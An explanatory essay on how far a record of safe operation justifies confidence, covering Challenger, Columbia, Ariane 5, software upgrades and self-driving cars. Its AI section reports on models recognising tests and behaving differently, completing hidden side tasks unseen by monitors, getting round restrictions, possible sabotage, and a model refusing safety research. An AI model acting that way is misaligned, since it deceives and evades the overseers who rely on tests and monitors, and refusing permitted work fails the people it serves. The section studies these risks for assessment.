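Even a safety check made the problem worse. Technicians tested each joint for leaks by blowing air between the two rings, and by early 1984 they had raised the test pressure to make sure the putty was not hiding a leak. The higher pressure could blow holes in the putty, and hot gas could later reach the rings through them. The test also pushed the first ring to the wrong side of its groove. Engineers had found field-joint damage on one of the first nine flights, but they found it on six of the next fifteen.

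The worst damage in the field joints came in January 1985, after the coldest launch so far. On another flight that April, the first ring in a nozzle joint failed and hot gas eroded the second. NASA responded in July with a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone resolved the problem or signed a waiver. The booster manager waived it for every later flight. On 31 July, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote in a memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, that the company had "mistakenly accepted" a policy of flying without fear of failure while it studied the joint. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the commission's finding that NASA had cut back its safety programmes while pressure for more flights grew.

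On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was 31°F. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly, and in a three-hour teleconference they advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature in the record. NASA officials later said the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Thiokol's managers withdrew to confer, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The Rogers Commission's *The Silent Safety Program* notes that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

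### Feynman's two objections

Before each flight, NASA reviewers often treated earlier safe returns as evidence that the seals were good enough. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort before the second. He argued that the damage to the seals varied from flight to flight and joint to joint for reasons the engineers could not explain, so they had no grounds for assuming the damage would be as mild next time.

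Comparing NASA to a Russian roulette player is slightly unfair, because the player already knows the odds and learns nothing about them by surviving. NASA did not know its odds, so each safe flight gave it some evidence about them. But only the seven flights with damaged seals showed whether a damaged seal would hold. The zero-failure bound after seven trials is 35 per cent, so this record could not rule out a disaster on one in every three flights with seal damage.

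Feynman also objected when officials claimed that the seals had a "safety factor of three". They reasoned that gas had eroded a ring a third of its radius deep on the cold flight of January 1985, while a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman argued that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. The seals were not designed to erode, so any erosion meant that the joint was not working as the designers had expected.

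The safety factor of three was also poorly supported. Engineers predicted erosion with a formula they had fitted to data from a similar material, and some of the data points were twice the predicted value. If erosion were twice as deep as predicted, the factor would fall to 1.5. Gas had also leaked past rings with little or no erosion, so the depth of erosion did not predict that kind of failure.

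Feynman found that NASA had loosened its rules for the Shuttle's main engines in a similar way. The original rule was to run two sample engines for twice as long as NASA planned to use the others. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds. Defenders called this conservative because one pump had run for 3,800 seconds without a crack, but two other pumps that ran at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Later tests showed cracks at 1,150 seconds, which meant the safety factor had fallen from 2 to less than 1.

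NASA then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, which made cracks a maintenance problem. Feynman conceded that this might be right, because mechanics could inspect the blades between flights and replace cracked ones. But the evidence that cracks grew slowly enough to be caught between flights included only three engines that had run for a long time with cracked blades.

Estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers, and the accident count could hardly show who was right. Feynman reported that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-rocket flights had failed, and thought that great care might bring the rate to a little below 1 in 100. If each of a Shuttle's two boosters had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the programme would have a 62 per cent chance of completing 24 flights without losing a vehicle to its boosters.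 If the chance were 1 in 100,000, it would be almost certain to complete them. The clean record was therefore only 1.6 times as likely at the managers' rate as at 1 in 100. Feynman pointed out that troubles and near failures were better evidence, because a vehicle as safe as the managers claimed should have produced almost none.

NASA had some reason to distrust numerical estimates. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* describes an early risk study that General Electric made for the agency during the Apollo programme, which put the chance of a successful Moon landing and return below 5 per cent. Apollo then succeeded on six of seven attempts. That record showed that this one calculation had been far too pessimistic, but it gave no information about the Shuttle's joints.

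### The flights missing from the chart

On the night before the launch, the two sides argued about whether cold damaged the seals. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989) reconstructed the data behind the argument. It describes a chart that plotted the number of damaged rings against joint temperature, but only for the seven flights with damage. Damage meant erosion, excessive heating, or gas blowing past a ring, which the Rogers Commission called thermal distress. The points formed a rough U. The coldest flight had three damaged rings, but a flight at 75°F had two, so temperature seemed to make no difference.

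The other 16 flights were missing because people thought that flights without damage contributed nothing. All 16 had taken place at 66°F or above.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged rings per damaged flight | Damaged rings per flight, all flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

Cold launches look barely worse than warm ones when only the damaged flights are counted, but about seven times worse when every flight is included. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest of 23 flights would all be among the seven with damage is 1 in 253. The pattern holds even without the extreme case of January 1985, since the chance that the three coldest remaining flights would all have damage is still only 1 in 77.

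Dalal and colleagues then estimated the risk of a launch at 31°F. For a joint to fail, gas had to erode the first ring, get past it, reach the second and get past that too. They estimated the chance of each step from flights and tests, and found a chance of at least 13 per cent that at least one of the Shuttle's six field joints would fail catastrophically. That is a risk of about 2.3 per cent for each joint. In a mathematics lesson on the accident, Glydon shows that if each joint has a 0.977 chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is 0.977⁶, or 0.87. Waiting for 60°F would have cut the overall risk to about 2 per cent.

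The estimate for 31°F is rough because it extends a trend 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data. The record of 24 safe flights has the same weakness, because it covers only the conditions of those flights, and most launched in warm weather.

### Fine-tuning until something breaks

Starbuck and Milliken distinguish three theories of how a success affects the odds of succeeding again. In the first, it has no effect, just as a coin that lands heads is no more likely to land heads the next time. In the second, success makes further success more likely because it shows that the people and equipment are capable. In the third, success makes further success less likely because people relax and cut what they think they no longer need, while failure prompts them to make repairs. NASA's managers acted on the second theory. Starbuck and Milliken think the third describes how fine-tuning changes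 the real odds.

A clean flight is a reason to lower the estimated risk of flying the same vehicle under the same conditions. But if the organisation treats each clean flight as a reason to change the vehicle, the real risk may rise while the estimate falls. Suppose the true risk starts at 1 in 1,000 per flight, and after every success managers make a small saving that raises it by 10 per cent. The chance of an accident would reach 50 per cent within 45 flights, compared with 693 if the risk stayed constant. Just before the 45th flight, the risk estimated by Laplace's rule would be 2.2 per cent and falling, while the true risk would be 6.6 per cent.

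Starbuck and Milliken trace fine-tuning to the different responsibilities of engineers and managers. Engineers are responsible for safety, so they ask for generous margins. Managers must also consider cost and schedule, and they know that engineers pad their requests, so they cut the margins. Each success seems to show that they were right to do so.

This habit makes an honest request look like an exaggerated one. Suppose an engineer who needs ten days of testing has learned to ask for twenty, and her manager has learned to grant half. She gets the ten days she needs. But if a colleague asks for the ten days he needs, the manager will give him five. When Thiokol's engineers said that 53°F was the limit, managers who were used to padding had no easy way to tell that they meant it.

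Starbuck and Milliken's strongest claim is that fine-tuning continues until a serious failure occurs. In the example it must, because only an accident can stop the cuts. But managers can stop earlier if they track a problem that occurs more often than crashes. Airlines tracked the failure rates of individual parts when they reduced overhauls, and engine shutdowns when they flew twin-engine planes far from land. NASA had a comparable warning in the damaged rings but treated the damage as tolerable.

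Defenders of fine-tuning can also point out that it is usually beneficial. Starbuck and Milliken themselves describe it as a result of people trying to learn from experience, and a company that never adjusted a working system would waste a great deal of money. Their theory is also partly based on the Challenger disaster. Anyone who looks backwards from the disaster will find a series of adjustments that led to it, but nobody investigates similar series in organisations that had no accident. The case therefore shows how fine-tuning can lead to disaster, but it can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

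### Deviance that looks normal

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed safety rules, though she had begun her research expecting to find that they had knowingly broken them under pressure to launch. Each time the joint did something unexpected, engineers analysed it, decided that the risk was acceptable and recorded the decision through the proper channels. The next review started from that decision. She called this the normalization of deviance, which a NASA training talk (2021) defines as the process by which people accept as normal "hardware that does not meet design intent".

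In her account, the engineers who knew the joint best, including some who opposed the final launch, helped to expand what counted as acceptable risk. Starbuck and Milliken instead attribute the lower standard to managers who trimmed what engineers requested. Giving engineers a veto would interrupt the bargaining that Starbuck and Milliken describe, but would do less to prevent engineers from gradually relaxing the standard themselves.

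Neither account depends on a reckless decision at any step. If reviewers compare the latest damage with that on the previous flight, they can accept a large total change as a series of small ones. Comparing the damage with the original design would have led to a different conclusion every time, because the design allowed no erosion.

The same pattern preceded the loss of Columbia. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the Shuttle's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and punched a hole in the left wing. Hot air entered the hole during the return to Earth on 1 February, and the orbiter broke up, killing seven people. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed foam that could damage the orbiter, yet investigators found foam loss on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which they had pictures. Repairing small dents in the orbiter's heat shield had become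 routine between flights, much as the cracked turbine blades had become a maintenance problem.

In October 2002, two flights before Columbia, a large piece of foam from the same part of the tank struck a booster, and NASA kept flying while engineers studied it. Earlier strikes showed that small pieces of foam usually caused small damage, but they were poor evidence of what a large piece would do to the front edge of the wing, which is made of a different material from the tiles that foam had dented before.

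### Near misses and rare events in the laboratory

Psychologists have tested whether people outside NASA make similar judgements. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, gave participants an account of a manager in charge of an unmanned spacecraft. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and higher than the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a storm. Those told that earlier drives had come through such storms were more willing to take the risk.

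The rover result may not be a mistake, since surviving one storm is some evidence that a rover will survive the next. The ratings are harder to defend, because a lucky outcome doesn't show that the manager judged well. An organisation that promotes people by their results will reward lucky managers as well as careful ones. However, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin later found that near misses made people more cautious when the description emphasised how close the harm had come.

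Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) studied a simpler form of the same problem in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. One group of participants read the odds of two gambles. A second group had to learn the odds by pressing two buttons on a screen, one for each gamble. Each press showed one sample outcome, and participants could press as often as they liked before making a single choice that counted.

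One of the choices closely resembles a decision about a safety margin. Participants could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32, which loses slightly more on average. Among those who read the odds, 36 per cent gambled, compared with 72 per cent of those who learned by pressing buttons.

The main explanation is sampling error. Participants typically pressed about 15 times, seven or eight per button. Someone who samples a 10 per cent risk seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss, and the gamble then looks safe to them. If everyone who never saw the loss took the gamble, and everyone else chose as the readers did, 67 per cent would have gambled. That is close to the actual figure, but only about 25 people in each group faced this choice, so the match is weak evidence.

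Later experiments support the explanation with some qualifications. Rakow, Demes and Newell (2008) gave some participants written odds that matched the samples other participants had drawn. The two groups chose in much the same way, which suggests that the samples caused most of the difference between choices from experience and choices from description, rather than a special weakness in learning from experience. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found a reliable gap between the two kinds of choice, with small samples as the largest cause. A smaller gap remained when sampling error was close to zero, so people also seem to treat experienced and described odds somewhat differently.

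Managers face a harder version of this experiment. The participants could have pressed the button 100 times for free, whereas each Shuttle launch cost a great deal and put a crew at risk. If each launch had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, a manager who oversaw ten would have an 82 per cent chance of never seeing one. Most managers would therefore accurately remember only successes, while a few would have seen a disaster and might think the risk far higher than it was.

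The experiments leave out much of what happened at NASA. Their participants chose alone, for small stakes and without a schedule to keep, and saw only the outcomes, whereas people at NASA also saw the damaged rings. Sampling error can explain why a run of safe flights felt reassuring, but not why people who examined the rings kept accepting the damage.

### What looks obvious afterwards

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. Fischhoff showed this in 1975 with accounts of historical events. Participants who knew the outcome gave it a higher probability than those who did not, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it.

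NASA's critics have the advantage of hindsight. Waivers were common, so the one for the O-rings is less damning than it looks in isolation. By the time of Columbia, about three-quarters of the Shuttle's 4,222 most critical items had one. The temperature chart may also make the decision to launch Challenger look easier than it was. Boisjoly and his co-authors later argued that the engineers did not have seal temperatures for every flight, and that their case rested on gas getting past the rings rather than on every kind of damage. The two flights with the most worrying signs of escaping gas had launched at 53°F and 75°F, so even the best evidence available the night before the launch looked mixed.

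Judging the months before the launch depends less on hindsight, because there were already warnings. Boisjoly's was six months old, the launch constraint was still formally in place, and NASA had known for years that the second ring might not work as a backup. The engineers also gave their advice before the launch. They could not prove that 31°F was dangerous, but the managers had no flight near that temperature to suggest it was safe. Even at the time, people could have recognized that it was a mistake to treat the lack of proof of danger as permission to launch.

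### Overreaction and forgetting

A disaster can distort judgement as much as a run of successes can. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. Gigerenzer estimated that the extra driving caused about 1,500 more road deaths over the following year, several times the number of people who died aboard the four hijacked planes.

Companies seem to alternate between prioritising safety and prioritising efficiency and innovation. *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (summarised for general readers in UT News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*) describes this cycle. A serious error pushes a company towards safety, but the effect fades and other priorities return, which contributes to later errors. NASA's own *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988), published 15 years before Columbia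 broke up, warned that organisations forget lessons as key people and management systems change.

The Gamma-Poisson update gives a rough idea of how fast concern should fade. With a prior of 1 in 100 that carries the weight of 100 flights, the estimated risk was 0.81 per cent after the first 24 Shuttle flights. The loss of Challenger would have raised it to 1.6 per cent. After the next 87 flights, all without the loss of a vehicle, it would have fallen only to 0.94 per cent, still higher than before Challenger. NASA had redesigned the booster joint by then, which justified a lower estimate for joint failure but did not reduce the danger from foam.

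## Does a safe record carry over to a new version or a new setting?

The Shuttles that flew after Challenger had a redesigned booster joint, so the first 24 flights were a record of a slightly different vehicle. Most organisations face a milder form of this problem, because they keep changing their equipment and how they use it. The zero-failure bound of 3/n assumes that the next trial has the same chance of failure as the n trials before it. A new version or a new use of a system can change that chance.

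### Software that had worked on Ariane 4

On 4 June 1996, Europe's new satellite launcher, Ariane 5, veered off course on its first flight and broke up after about 40 seconds. The fault lay in software that had worked well on its predecessor, Ariane 4. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains that the rocket carried two identical units that measured its orientation and movement. Each unit ran a routine that aligned its sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, when it no longer had a purpose. On Ariane 4, the extra running time let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds, without spending 45 minutes or more on a new alignment. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that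 the engineers thought it unwise to change something that worked.

One step in the routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. A larger number would cause an error and shut the unit down. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error, but they protected only four, because they wanted to keep at least 20 per cent of the computer's capacity free as a margin. They reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

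The reasoning about the variable related to horizontal speed was sound for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. If the variable rose in proportion to that speed, an Ariane 4 would have used only about a fifth of the available range at the same point in flight where Ariane 5 exceeded it. That factor of five is larger than the 1.5 that aircraft designers use, but it applied only to Ariane 4's trajectory. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables.

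About 37 seconds into the flight sequence, the backup unit shut down. The active unit, which ran the same software, failed within a tenth of a second and began sending diagnostic data. The main computer treated these data as flight measurements and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The backup could protect the rocket from a random hardware fault in one unit, but not from a design error in both. The board thought Ariane's engineers had concentrated too much on random faults and had assumed that software was correct unless someone found an error. It recommended treating software as faulty until it had been shown to be correct.

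Ariane 4's record could not have revealed the danger, because the rocket's trajectory kept the variable within the limit. Leaving the conversion unprotected would have made no difference even over a hundred more flights.

The board concluded that a ground test feeding the units simulated signals for an Ariane 5 flight would have exposed the fault. But the project's partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the units' specification, and nobody ran that test. The engineers had also planned to include real units in simulations of the whole flight. In 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already fully qualified. The board accepted that their reasons were technically valid, but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

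Keeping the old software was reasonable, since any change can introduce a new fault. The mistake was failing to test it in the new conditions. The European Space Agency's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the remedies the agency adopted, which included switching off the alignment routine after lift-off and testing the units' electronics with real trajectories.

### When a standard accepts "proven in use"

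Safety standards allow companies to rely on a device's history under certain conditions. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, calls this "proven in use" evidence. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2021) requires the new application to be clearly comparable with the old one. The device's user must have records of the hours in service and of each revision of its built-in software, along with evidence of how the manufacturer controls quality and design changes. The user must also have a formal, regularly reviewed system for collecting failure data that separates dangerous failures from safe ones.

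An invented example shows how much these conditions can matter. A manufacturer's pressure sensors have run for 3 million hours in total, and no customer has reported a dangerous failure. Two-thirds of those hours came from an older version of the software, and half the rest came from a gentler use than the buyer plans. Customers also report only one in five dangerous failures.

| Hours included | Hours that count as evidence | Zero-failure bound per million hours |
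|---|---|---|
| All hours | 3,000,000 | 1 |
| Current version only | 1,000,000 | 3 |
| Current version in comparable use | 500,000 | 6 |
| The same, allowing for unreported failures | 100,000 | 30 |

The units on Ariane 5 nearly met the condition on version, because their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. They failed the condition on comparable use, but noticing this required knowing that horizontal speed mattered. The board noted that the units' specification did not state the operating limits that the software imposed. If it had, the engineers could have compared those limits with the new trajectory.

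If only the current version's hours count, repairing a fault resets the product's record because the repair creates a new version, even though it may also make the product safer. It seems reasonable to give the new version some credit for the old one's history, but it is hard to decide how much.

### How doubt about an upgrade erodes the old record

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, answer this with conservative Bayesian inference, which reports the least favourable conclusion that an assessor's beliefs allow. In their simplest case, the old system fails on exactly 1 call in 1,000, and nobody has tested the replacement. An assessor who is certain that the replacement is no worse can carry the old figure over. If she is only 90 per cent sure, her worst-case estimate is

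0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

or about 1 in 10. The worst possibility consistent with her belief is that the replacement matches the old system with 90 per cent probability and otherwise fails every time. Ten per cent of doubt has made the estimate a hundred times worse. Even a doubt of 1 in 1,000 would double it.

The obvious objection is that hardly any upgrade fails on every call. If the assessor could show that even a worse replacement would fail on at most 1 call in 100, her estimate would improve to about 1 in 500. A short test can provide much of this reassurance. In another example from Littlewood and colleagues, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails on at most 1 call in 1,000, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. Her worst-case estimate starts at about 1 in 9. It falls to 1 in 195 after 10 calls without a failure, and to about 1 in 960 after 1,000.

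Laplace's rule, which ignores the old system, gives 1 in 12 after 10 clean calls and 1 in 1,002 after 1,000. The comparison is rough because Laplace's rule does not give a worst case. But it suggests that the old record helps most when the new version has had little testing and adds little once the new version has a long record of its own.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an assessor who is certain a new version is no worse than the old one can still be too optimistic if she reuses her beliefs about the old version as her prior, even though doing so seems cautious. Suppose she thought the old system had an even chance of being faultless, and otherwise failed on 1 call in 100. Engineers then repair the most common faults, so that a faulty system now fails on only 1 call in 1,000. The new version passes 500 tests. If she uses her old prior, she will put the chance of failure on the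 next call at about 1 in 15,000, because a system with the old fault would almost certainly have failed by then. The correct figure is about 1 in 2,600. A clean test record is weaker evidence after the repair, because a system with the rarer fault has a 61 per cent chance of passing all 500 tests.

### From one AI model to the next

AI developers often replace their models, usually with more capable ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) considers the danger that one of its Claude models, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6, might sabotage an organisation that uses it, for instance by altering the results of safety research. Part of the case for trusting Opus 4.6 is the record of earlier models, especially Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reasons that people had used these earlier models so widely that a consistent harmful goal would probably have produced warning signs, and it had seen none. Because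 Opus 4.6 was similar to Opus 4.5 in training and ability, Anthropic thought it very unlikely to have such a goal either.

This argument is partly about how Anthropic makes models. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) examines the same kind of argument for ordinary software. An assessor needs records from many programs rather than a long record from one, as with the product families that Littlewood and Wright studied. She also cannot be certain that the earlier programs were faultless, because she knows only that they have not failed yet.

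Anthropic lists 17 Claude models before Opus 4.6. Even if all 17 were free of dangerous goals and came from one unchanging process, the zero-failure bound on the chance that the next model has such goals would be 16 per cent. The company therefore needs other evidence and has some, including tests of the new model and studies of its internal workings. It considers none of its main claims sufficient alone.

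Anthropic also says that the argument from earlier models cannot show in advance that all future models will be safe. It works only if the earlier model had similar training and was not dramatically less capable, and if people watched it closely and found no significant warning signs. These requirements resemble the proven-in-use conditions. The company also lists changes that would cast doubt on its February conclusions, such as a model with at least five times as much reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or a gain in reasoning equal to three months of progress at the pace of early 2025. Apart from very small patches, any further training calls for at least a partial repeat of the tests before wide use, because a little training can change a model's behaviour a great deal.

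The condition on reporting is hard to meet. For more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's employees, a second AI model checks at least a tenth of the code edits and commands that Claude produces. Anthropic sees much less of what Claude does for its customers. Employees must also approve some commands before they run, but this check appears weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Anthropic thinks this is probably because almost every command people review is harmless, so they become less careful, which would mean that the safe record has weakened one of the safety margins.

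By April, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it used heavily itself and offered to a small number of customers. The jump in ability from Opus 4.6 was larger than between previous releases. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic therefore gave the record of earlier models less weight, while still counting it as some evidence. Anthropic also warned that its findings would not automatically extend to later models.

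Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-behaved model so far, but also riskier than any before it. Both can be true because risk depends on how likely a model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security, just as the accident rate with a margin in place is d × q. Anthropic considers the two separately. If a new model made half as many attempts but each was three times as likely to succeed, the risk would rise by 50 per cent. Mythos Preview was better at getting round restrictions, and people let it work more independently. Anthropic concluded that its existing safeguards would not be enough to keep the risk low as models improved.

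The company still rated the overall risk as very low in both documents. But it was judging its own products, and it published the documents before the incidents that AI developers disclosed that summer.

### When a model recognises a test

Much of the evidence about a new AI model before release comes from tests. Ariane 5's units would have failed in a realistic simulation as they did in flight, but an AI model may notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently. If it does, a clean test record is weak evidence of how the model will behave in real use.

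Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at some fixed rate. After 3,000 clean tests, the zero-failure bound would normally be 1 in 1,000. If the model recognised 90 per cent of the tests, only 300 would count and the bound would be 1 in 100. If it recognised 99 per cent, only 30 would count and the bound would be about 1 in 10. The testers do not know how many tests the model recognised, so they do not know which bound applies.

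In its February report, Anthropic called this possibility the biggest challenge for its assessments of model behaviour. In its written reasoning, Opus 4.6 mentioned about as often as Opus 4.5 that it might be in a test. This had a moderate effect on its behaviour, mainly on its willingness to help with harmful requests. Counting such remarks gives only a rough idea of how many tests a model recognises, since models sometimes leave important information out of their written reasoning.

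To make their scenarios more realistic, Anthropic's testers used the instructions and tools that employees use in real work and filtered out messages that looked artificial. They also altered the model's internal activity to suppress signs that it believed it was in a test, and ran most of the important tests both with and without this change. If the model had behaved much worse with the change, that would have shown that the ordinary results made it look safer than it was. Based on all its evidence, including data from real use, Anthropic thought the problem was manageable for Opus 4.6 but expected it to remain a significant challenge.

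Real use provides another check, because if earlier models had behaved well only in tests, their behaviour should have changed after release, at least in situations they took to be real. Anthropic had seen no major change. This is useful evidence about the earlier models but weaker evidence about a new one. The company also acknowledges that a model that consistently evaded detection would leave the same record. Anthropic's tests had also missed some behaviour for more ordinary reasons. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.5 sometimes refused to help with safety research, which Anthropic's own testers had not noticed.

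A developer can also try to show that a model cannot hide much. In a test called SHADE-Arena, testers ask a model to complete a secret side task while appearing to work only on its main one. Opus 4.6 succeeded 18 per cent of the time when a monitor could read its written reasoning. Anthropic does not regard this result as strong evidence, partly because the testers made only a modest effort to bring out the model's full ability. It said that a score above 60 per cent would clearly be a reason for concern. If attempts were independent, a model that succeeded 18 per cent of the time would have about a 0.6 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row, compared with 22 per cent for a model that succeeded 60 per cent of the time.

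This reassurance weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview still struggled to act subtly, though less than earlier models had. A model that misbehaves rarely enough may also pass tests without recognising them. If it misbehaved once in 100,000 uses on average, it would have a 97 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests, but would misbehave about 30 times in 3 million uses after release. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could deliberately keep its failures that rare, but had no confidence in the results because the test had clearly not brought out the model's full ability.

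## When is a self-driving car's record good enough to remove the human supervisor?

Self-driving cars can also have faults too rare for testing to find. About one person dies on American roads for every 92 million miles of driving, so a car could be several times as deadly as a human driver and still get through years of trials without a death. Companies have a strong reason to remove the employee who supervises the car during those trials, because a taxi with a paid supervisor costs almost as much to run as one with a driver.

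### The 275-million-mile test

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure bound to the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they were no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the zero-failure test for injuries required only 3.9 million miles.

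Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has now driven almost exactly the first distance. It reports 271.3 million miles with no human driver up to the end of June 2026. But it removed the supervisors long before that, and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that at about that time Waymo's cars had driven a little over 20 million miles in autonomous mode. Even if nobody had died in those miles, the upper bound on their death rate would have been about 14 times the human rate. Most of those miles were also driven with a supervisor on board.

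The road record therefore could not have justified the decision, and Waymo doesn't claim that it did. The company says it judges readiness with a safety case, a structured argument that draws on tests, simulations and hazard analysis. It says it uses road data afterwards to check that judgement.

### From two people in the car to one

Uber reduced its supervision on much weaker evidence. Its test cars originally carried two employees, one behind the wheel and another who logged the software's mistakes. Around October 2017, Uber cut this to one. It told The New York Times in 2018 that the second person had been there to record data, not to keep the car safe, and that a new display let the remaining operator do the logging. Some employees had warned managers that a person alone would find it harder to stay alert through hours of monotonous driving.

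Uber had announced two million test miles by the end of 2017. Two million miles without a death gives a zero-failure bound of about 140 times the human death rate. The operators' interventions were far more informative. The newspaper reported that in March 2018 Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles between interventions in Arizona. At the target rate, a car would need help about eight times every 100 miles. Most of these situations would not have ended in a crash, but they showed that the car still depended heavily on its operator.

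On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her and could not predict her path, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software drove, and had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking to avoid false alarms. These choices left the operator to prevent a crash, but she was looking at her phone until about a second before the impact.

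The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment and ineffective oversight of operators. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely checked the footage. The NTSB found that removing the second person gave the remaining one more to do and took away a backup against human error. Uber may have described the second person's job accurately, but someone hired to log data can also notice when a colleague stops watching the road. A crash count would not have shown that benefit. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car.

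Fewer takeovers would not have proved that one operator was enough. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn that better software probably makes human supervisors worse at stepping in, because they trust the car more and pay less attention. Suppose a car needs its operator to take over once in 1,000 miles, and the operator fails to do so 1 time in 1,000. That gives one accident per million miles. If better software reduces the need for takeovers to once in 10,000 miles, but the less attentive operator now misses 1 in 50, the accident rate doubles to two per million miles.

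### Waymo's record on injuries

Waymo estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the crash reductions in its latest figures, released in September (Waymo, 2026). The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's own crashes.

| Crash outcome | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
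|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The reduction in injury crashes has been stable as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts an earlier comparison, covering 7.1 million miles, that found 80 per cent fewer. The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up almost half of its total.

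Self-driving companies must report even minor contact to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, whereas most human crash data come from police reports. To make the two comparable, Waymo focuses on crashes with injuries or airbags, leaves out freeways, and adjusts the human rates to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes go unreported to police and raises the human figure accordingly. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82.

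An independent study by IIHS researchers reached a similar conclusion. They used crash reports that companies filed from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, they had only 35 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes, and in Austin their rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers, though the Austin sample was small.

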